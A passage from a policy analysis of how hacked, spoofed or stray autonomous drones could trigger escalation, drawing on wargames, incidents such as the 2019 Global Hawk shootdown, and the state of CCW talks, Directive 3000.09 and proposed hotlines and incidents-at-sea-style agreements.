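Fear can spread from one side to the other. If drones would decide the war, two rivals that each put the chance of war at 50 percent would wait. But if one disperses its drones to protect them, the other may see this as preparation for an attack, raise its estimate to 65 percent and strike.

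The table also assumes that attacking early saves the drones. That is true if the rival is about to bring in new jammers, but not if the drones already contain a flaw that the rival can exploit at any time, because they would fail in an early attack too. A navy that discovers such a flaw has a good reason to delay a war until it has fixed the drones.

Autonomous weapons may also make an attack more tempting. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War* models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country, and suggests that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving the chances of success, lowering the economic cost and raising the political benefits of fighting. An aggressor that doubted its own drones would expect them to improve its chances of success less.

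History is fairly reassuring. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in a 1995 article that pre-emptive wars, which a state starts because it expects an imminent attack, almost never happen (cited in Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future*, 2019).

### A wargame about hacked nuclear command

The wargame by Schneider and colleagues tested whether a state that fears its weapons are at risk will use them early. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a crisis with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

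The organisers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. The third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and the fourth had neither.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | Vulnerability only | Neither |
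|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | 41% | 38% | 28% | 28% |
| Used their exploit, second scenario | 82% | 92% | – | – |
| Used nuclear weapons, second scenario | 21% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and none of the teams with only a vulnerability used them in the second. Those teams should have been the most likely to do so in the second scenario if fear of losing weapons caused first strikes. In surveys, 60 percent of the players in that group said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so after the second.

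Teams with an exploit were more dangerous than teams without one. The organisers had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical terms, with the same uncertainties, but players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these plans, 39 included a cyber attack on the neighbour's nuclear command, and 19 combined that attack with other means, such as air strikes. More than 30 percent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans anyway.

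Some vulnerable teams took a different risk by giving junior commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate even if the neighbour had only attacked the command system. A navy worried about its drones' command links might likewise let the drones choose their own targets, which would make accidents more likely.

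Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most wargames provide, but only about ten teams used nuclear weapons. The teams also had no live opponent, and the organisers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The result is hard to apply to drones mainly because many players were determined to avoid nuclear war, whereas a government might use drones early far more readily than nuclear missiles.

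### Mistaking a stray drone for an attack

Horowitz and colleagues also describe accidental escalation, in which a state never intended the act. One compromised drone can cause both accidental and inadvertent escalation. If a rival's false signals send the navy's drone into a neutral ferry, the navy has escalated by accident and the rival inadvertently, though the ferry's government may see only an attack by the navy.

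An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that governments are more likely to interpret machine errors as deliberate when tensions are high. It cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship with an automated combat system, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. Iran's leaders called the attack deliberate. This supports the idea that governments misread accidents, but Iran didn't widen the war. Exhausted after nearly eight years of fighting Iraq, it accepted a UN ceasefire resolution later that month.

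A closer parallel to a diverted drone occurred in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and India took two days to admit the accident publicly. Pakistan protested but did not fire back. Horowitz and colleagues also note that past accidents raised tensions between countries many times but did not lead to escalation. However, the Indian missile killed nobody and arrived alone, in peacetime.

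A single drone can still set off serious fighting. According to The Forge, an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace in February 2018. Israel shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened to calm the fighting. The drone had done no damage. Israel responded to what it believed was a deliberate enemy attack, and a diverted drone could have looked the same on its radar.

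### Fights that nobody ordered

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other during a crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could start the shooting. Rivals don't test their software together, so nobody could test beforehand how the two swarms would interact.

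Interacting programs have already surprised their owners. In 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million. In the "flash crash" of 2010, high-speed trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices, and automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Altmann and Sauer point out that there is no authority above states to suspend a battle in the same way.

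During the Cold War, people stopped several false alarms from leading to nuclear war, including one caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and another caused by a training tape. Ballistic missiles would have taken 10 to 30 minutes to arrive, which left some time to check. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar".

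*The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) adds that machines may fail to de-escalate. If one side reduces its attacks to make room for talks, weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity may respond to the lull by advancing.

Compromise adds to the danger because an outsider could deliberately create a false sign of attack, for example by spoofing one swarm so that it flies towards the other. Even without an outsider, the risk can build up over repeated encounters. If each encounter between patrolling swarms had a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a fight, 500 encounters would have about a 39 percent chance of causing at least one (1 − 0.999^500). Human supervisors may not prevent this because they may defer to the machine's judgement, a tendency called automation bias that Horowitz and colleagues warn about.

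There is a little experimental evidence for this danger. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame with autonomous systems and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. A single game can show that this kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

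Experienced national security professionals don't seem to become more aggressive just because a rival may be using AI. In early 2023, CSIS ran randomised crisis games for its *Algorithmic Stability* project with players who had at least ten years' experience in the field, and varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategies. However, the games tested human decisions, so they provide little evidence about how two swarms would react to each other directly.

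A newer study by Kenneth Payne replaced the human players with AI models in simulated nuclear crises. Over many turns, the models had to reflect on the situation, forecast the opponent's behaviour and then act. Payne called the results "sobering", according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, but commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from them. The results are more relevant to governments that might let AI models advise on decisions in a nuclear crisis than to drones, which run much simpler software.

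A clash between swarms also isn't yet a war. If the swarms destroy only machines in the first few minutes, leaders can still call a halt, provided they can communicate with their weapons. Altmann and Sauer themselves expect this kind of escalation only when both sides have such swarms.

### A third party that wants a war

A provocateur might hijack a weapon to start a war between other countries, whereas a state that spoofs a drone to protect a port usually has no such aim. Nuclear strategists call a war that an outsider starts between two others a catalytic war. James Johnson, a researcher on nuclear weapons and AI, raises the related question of how non-nuclear states and non-state groups might use AI to put pressure on nuclear states. There seems to be very little research on how an outsider might use a hijacked weapon to start a catalytic war, although Lithuania's 2026 warning about rebuilt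 Ukrainian drones described a similar plot.

The record of harmless accidents is a poor guide to the danger of a deliberate takeover, because drones that stray at random mostly come down in fields or the sea. An attacker trying to provoke escalation would wait for a crisis and choose a target likely to cause outrage, such as a parliament or a crowded station.

But choosing a target requires a real takeover, so a provocateur would often find it easier to launch a captured or copied drone. The provocateur also has to deceive both governments. If they talk and compare flight records, they may discover the plot and turn on the provocateur together. The plot is most likely to succeed when the two governments already expect to fight and no longer believe each other.

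### Losing a machine or losing a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether governments respond less forcefully when they lose a drone than when they lose a crewed aircraft. The wargame had 28 players with military experience, divided at random into seven teams that acted as American military planners. In the scenario, an enemy missile had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. For four teams the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, and for three it was a plane whose crew of four died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

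All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. Seven teams is a small sample, but if the type of aircraft had made no difference, the probability that the three teams proposing strikes would be the three that lost a crew is only 1 in 35. The discussions also differed in tone. An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off," while a player on a team that had lost a drone joked about sending the enemy a bill for the Predator.

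The teams that lost a drone still wanted to deter further attacks. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, a higher alert level and a show of force. One team planned to send fighter jets with future drone flights, which would put pilots at risk the next time the enemy fired.

Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the enemy had shot down a drone than when it had shot down a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths alone don't explain the difference.

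Two incidents between Turkey and Russia in 2015 allow a similar comparison. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone in Turkish airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew was not the only difference between the two incidents, since the jet was also shot down second and was more valuable.

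Drones could lead to more escalation overall even if they provoke milder responses. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. The Pardee School's report on a talk about the book attributes the increase in conflicts to moral hazard, meaning that leaders take more risks when their own people are not in danger. If, hypothetically, crewed aircraft led to 10 confrontations, each with a 10 percent chance of escalating, and drones led to 30, each with a 5 percent chance, the expected number of escalations would be 1 with crewed aircraft and 1.5 with drones.

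### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. The United States instead launched cyber attacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries. Trump said, "We had nobody in the drone", and added that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

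The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the 2019 incident didn't start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's remark supports this, and the United States showed similar restraint in 2011, when it decided not to raid Iran to recover a lost RQ-170. But Trump had already ordered a strike in 2019 before calling it off, and he or another president might have let it go ahead under different circumstances.

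The Forge uses the same incident to argue that drones cause escalation, because Iran would probably have been more reluctant to fire on a crewed aircraft. The two interpretations are compatible. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected little retaliation.

The two governments also disagreed about where the drone had been. Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace, and the United States said it had stayed over international waters. No public evidence suggests that anyone had spoofed it, but spoofing could produce this kind of dispute. The owner would rely on the false position the drone reported, the other side would rely on its own radar, and each would accuse the other of lying.

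### If a diverted drone kills people

In the wargames and in 2019, the country deciding how to respond had lost a drone. Lin-Greenberg explains restraint by arguing that such a loss causes little anger and creates little need to weaken the enemy. If a diverted drone hit an apartment block and killed people, their government would suspect the drone's owner of the attack. Neither reason for restraint would apply to that government, so there is little basis for expecting it to respond the same way.

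Such a government might hold back for other reasons. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów, and some early reports said it was Russian. Poland and NATO soon concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air defence missile, and nobody retaliated. As with the Ukrainian drones of 2026, the weapon came from a friendly country with no motive to attack.

If the weapon belongs to an enemy, the public may be certain only that people died during the weeks it takes to check the claim of interference. Leaders who want to wait for the evidence would then have to resist pressure that Lin-Greenberg's drone teams never faced.

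### Interference with nuclear warning

An attack on a drone's communications could also affect nuclear forces. Klare (2023) explains in *Assessing the Dangers* that the major powers use many of the same early-warning and communications links for conventional and nuclear forces, an overlap that James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls "entanglement". An attacker might disrupt a satellite link just to stop some drones, but the other side might conclude that a nuclear strike was about to begin and launch its own weapons before it lost them.

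In Laird's example, set around 2030, NATO sends swarms against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help expel an invasion force from the Baltic states. NATO would regard this as part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow might see it as the start of an attack on the networks that its nuclear forces also need.

According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the most dangerous cyber attacks exploit people's trust in data. Operators know something is wrong when a warning screen goes blank, but they may believe one that shows missiles that don't exist.

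Horowitz and colleagues warn that someone could also hack an uncrewed vehicle that carries nuclear weapons. They expect that the states most willing to accept the risks of such systems will be those that most doubt their ability to retaliate. Those states may also have the fewest ways to check whether a warning is false.

The restraint shown by the vulnerable teams in Schneider's 2023 wargame only partly answers the concern. They read an intelligence report about a weakness in their command system and had time to discuss it, rather than having to decide within minutes whether the missiles on a screen were real. *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* describes Schneider's later crisis games, which test how the structure of an early-warning network affects nuclear stability.

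In the Cold War false alarms, people could check a warning against other information. That check would be much less useful if an attacker falsified several sources at once. Governments may also set a low threshold for acting on a perceived threat. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively if a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" appears to be "on the horizon".

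## Which rules and agreements address the risk?

No treaty specifically requires states to protect autonomous weapons against compromise. General rules still apply, including those on state responsibility for diverted weapons, but the texts that deal with hacking or loss of control are either voluntary or one country's internal policy. These texts focus on the weapon's owner and do little to restrain an outsider who interferes with it.

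### One principle out of eleven

The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a formal expert group in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles. The sixth is that states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical security, "cyber-security against hacking or data spoofing", and the risk of terrorists obtaining them.

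The United States, Russia and China all accepted this wording, but it doesn't bind them. A state can comply just by considering the problem. The principle sets no standard of protection and doesn't cover what an owner should do after losing control of a weapon.

The expert group's later draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or cyber security, but some of its provisions would help indirectly. Under these, states should be able to deactivate a weapon in time or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself, and they should limit where and how long it operates and how many attacks it can make. The draft also prohibits using weapons whose effects can't be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires, and a lawyer could argue that a weapon with a known, unrepaired flaw falls under this ban.

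Other provisions suggest that the drafters had malfunctions in mind rather than intruders. For example, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly "without human intervention". If an intruder changes the target list, a human has intervened, so the provision, read literally, offers no protection. States must also have internal procedures for investigating possible violations of humanitarian law, but the draft doesn't require them to share the results with a country the weapon hit.

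By July 2026 the draft also required a weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Traceability could help investigators distinguish interference from a malfunction. The ICRC asked for two main additions, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Neither addition would prevent false images from causing a model to misclassify a ferry as a warship.

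The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The day before, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, had removed a paragraph on manufacturing, among other things, because some delegations objected to the word "shall", which implied a treaty, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted its removal. France and Portugal pointed out that the group was not negotiating a treaty.

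The report's definition of an autonomous weapon may matter for security because it covers weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording could include sensors and analysis software that only supply a weapon with data. States might then have to include that software in the legal reviews that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Reviewing it would be sensible because corrupted data can misdirect an intact weapon, but it isn't clear that states intended this.

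### What the review conference decided

The CCW's review conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an "instrument" but did not mandate treaty negotiations. States will decide afterwards whether to make the instrument binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. However, the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

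According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the draft mandate at about 2 a.m. on the last day was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3.30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold criticises the outcome, but Jurist also reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient.

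Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The result leaves states two years in which they could propose restoring the 2019 wording on hacking and spoofing. Agreeing on that wording should be easier than agreeing on a ban, because every state with such weapons wants to keep them secure. A rule against interfering with other states' weapons would be much harder to agree on, because armed forces regard jamming and spoofing as ordinary defence.

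Russia is also unlikely to accept detailed requirements. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said states should decide for themselves how to keep human control over these weapons, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### The American directive

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 is more specific. It requires weapons to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that can't stay within those limits must end the attack or ask an operator for further input, and all weapons must be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The directive also requires protection against tampering and cyber attack, with the level of protection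 based on the harm an unauthorised party could do.

These requirements are good, but spoofing can defeat the limit on area, because a drone whose false position reading places it inside the permitted area won't stop or signal for help.

The directive binds the department's own staff. Other governments can't enforce it, a defence secretary can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the special senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Compliance also depends on testing, and the Pentagon's test office has lost most of its civilian posts. The January 2023 version still appears to be in force, though there is some debate over whether its definitions need an overhaul.

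### Declarations and summits

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they should test military AI rigorously throughout its life and be able to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration refers to security only in general terms, provides for no inspections and isn't legally binding.

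A separate series of summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) has produced similar texts. The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Of the 85 countries there, 35 endorsed its declaration, including Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, but the United States and China did not.

| Text | States endorsing | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
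| The Hague summit, 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 by late 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No | No |
| A Coruña summit, 2026 | 35 | No | No | No |

Support fell sharply in 2026, even though the text was voluntary. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but fear accepting tighter limits than their adversaries do. This explanation is less convincing for security measures than for limits on use, because a state that protects its drones from hackers gains an advantage. A state may still avoid a promise that invites questions about how well its weapons work.

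The closest thing to a general rule against outside interference comes from UN talks on cyber security. The United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) refers to eleven voluntary norms. One is that states should not damage critical infrastructure that serves the public, but none specifically protects weapons. Another is that states should report software vulnerabilities responsibly, which could help owners whose systems share a flaw. However, a proposal to add the reporting norm to the talks' list of confidence-building measures lacked broad support, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

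### Could an incidents-at-sea agreement work for drones?

Confidence-building measures are steps, such as notifications and agreed signals, that help rivals avoid misreading each other. The most often cited model is the agreement on incidents at sea that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972. Their warships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* two days in a row.

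The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and not aim guns or missiles at the other side's ships in mock attacks. It didn't limit the size of either navy or ban surveillance. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from both navies met every year to review them. Serious incidents became rarer, although relations between the two countries were also improving at the time.

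In 2021 the American specialists Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. It could set minimum distances between patrolling drones, or forbid them to open fire in response to certain manoeuvres. That would address the danger of two swarms starting a fight nobody ordered. Software might follow a distance rule more consistently than an aggressive captain would.

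Each side could use radar and cameras to check that the other follows the rules about movement, as the two navies did. To check a rule about when the software may fire, it would have to see the software, which no military would willingly show to a rival. A state might also refuse such rules because predictable drones are easier to exploit. An opponent that knows the drones always turn away at 500 metres can push them out of an area.

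The comparison with the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement is weakest when someone has hijacked the drone. The agreement assumed that each navy controlled its own ships, so the captain or the navy was responsible for any dangerous manoeuvre. A hijacked drone can break the rules against its owner's wishes, and an owner who broke them deliberately can blame a hijacker. An annual meeting would help resolve such cases only if both sides were willing to compare flight records.

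Crews also wanted to avoid collisions that might kill them. Governments using cheap drones may accept collisions, or even provoke them to see how the other side reacts. The 1972 agreement also applied on and over the high seas, between two countries at peace. In 1988, Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The drones that strayed in 2026 also entered national territory, and they came from a war between other countries.

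A less famous 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer fit. It aimed to prevent dangerous military activities in peacetime, and covered accidental entry into the other's territory and interference with command networks in ways that could hurt people or damage equipment. If one side's forces detected such interference, they could tell the other side, which had to stop it if its own forces were responsible. An updated version could also cover interference with satellite navigation, but it would still be difficult to apply during a war, when interference is often intentional.

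### Reporting a lost weapon

A hotline could keep a government from mistaking a stray drone for an attack. The country that lost control of the drone would report the loss, the drone's last known position, its likely path and whether it was armed. The receiving country could check the report against its own radar. Belarus gave Lithuania such a warning in May 2026, although the drone did not belong to Belarus.

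The warning has to be quick. A drone flying at 180 km/h that leaves its route 60 km from a border can reach it in 20 minutes. In that time, someone has to notice the problem, get permission to admit it and reach an officer on the other side who can alert the air defences. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline for decades, yet India took two days to publicly admit its accidental missile launch in 2022.

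The biggest weakness of a hotline is that the owner may not know anything is wrong. A spoofed drone may transmit data showing that it is on course, and a drone without a command link may send nothing. A hotline would therefore work better for jamming or a visible malfunction than for a successful deception. Owners could partly solve this by reporting any drone that failed to arrive, but by then the drone would usually have crashed.

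A state may refuse to report a lost drone because the warning reveals a weakness, helps the other country shoot the drone down and makes later denials impossible. An aggressor could also falsely report a drone as lost just before a deliberate strike. Repeated false reports would let it observe how a neighbour's defences respond, and might lead the neighbour to ignore the next report.

A hotline also does not ensure that anyone answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A hotline is cheap and worth having, but it works best between governments that already want to avoid a fight.

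### Marks and transponders

An identification mark on a drone could stop a government from blaming the wrong owner. The simplest version is a serial number on several parts of the drone, which investigators could check against the owner's records. A radio transponder would identify the drone in flight, and a digital signature would make its messages hard to forge. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that people nearby would know to be careful.

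Armed forces have good reason to reject transponders during an attack, because a drone that broadcasts its presence is easier to shoot down. They might accept transponders for peacetime patrols. Even then, a mark showing that no person is in control could encourage a rival to test the drone or fire on it.

Marks on a weapon, like its wreckage, don't show who launched it or whether someone diverted it. In the false-flag attack that Lithuania warned about, genuine serial numbers would make the deception more convincing, unless Ukraine kept a record of every drone it lost and shared that record quickly.

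### Notice of interference near borders

A state that jams or spoofs near a border could warn its neighbours first. This would help airlines and ships avoid the area and let air defences expect stray drones. The United States already publishes notices before many of its GPS tests.

This is the easiest of these proposals to check, because neighbours that monitor signals could quickly tell that interference had occurred without notice, although they might not know which drone it had affected.

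Defenders can't give much notice of interference that they switch on when drones approach. Advance notice would also tell the attacker when and where to expect it. A standing notice covering a large area for several months would reveal less, but would be less useful to pilots. Russia has another reason not to give notice, since it usually denies interfering with navigation in Europe.

A state could use a notice as an excuse, telling its neighbours that they had accepted the risk. An agreement would therefore need to specify that a warning doesn't remove the duty to limit harm. Existing radio law offers only limited help, because the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio frequencies, forbids harmful interference but leaves states largely free in how they run military radio equipment.

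### Leaving nuclear command alone

A pledge not to interfere with nuclear command and warning systems would address the most dangerous misunderstanding, in which a state mistakes an attack on a drone's satellite link for the start of a nuclear strike. A partial precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war.

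In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment wouldn't stop either country, or a third, from feeding false information to the people who make the decision.

Such a pledge would be very hard to check. An intruder spying on a command system may look exactly like one preparing to disable it, and a state that finds an intruder may not want to reveal how. A government that hopes to stop enemy missiles before launch has a strong reason to refuse to sign, or to sign and hide its access.

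The overlap between nuclear and conventional communications also complicates the pledge. To make the pledge clear, each state would have to name the protected satellites and links, which would also give an enemy a list of valuable targets. A state could also route its drones' commands through a protected satellite, then accuse anyone who jammed them of threatening its nuclear forces. Separating nuclear from conventional traffic would make the pledge more credible, but it would require new satellites and ground equipment.
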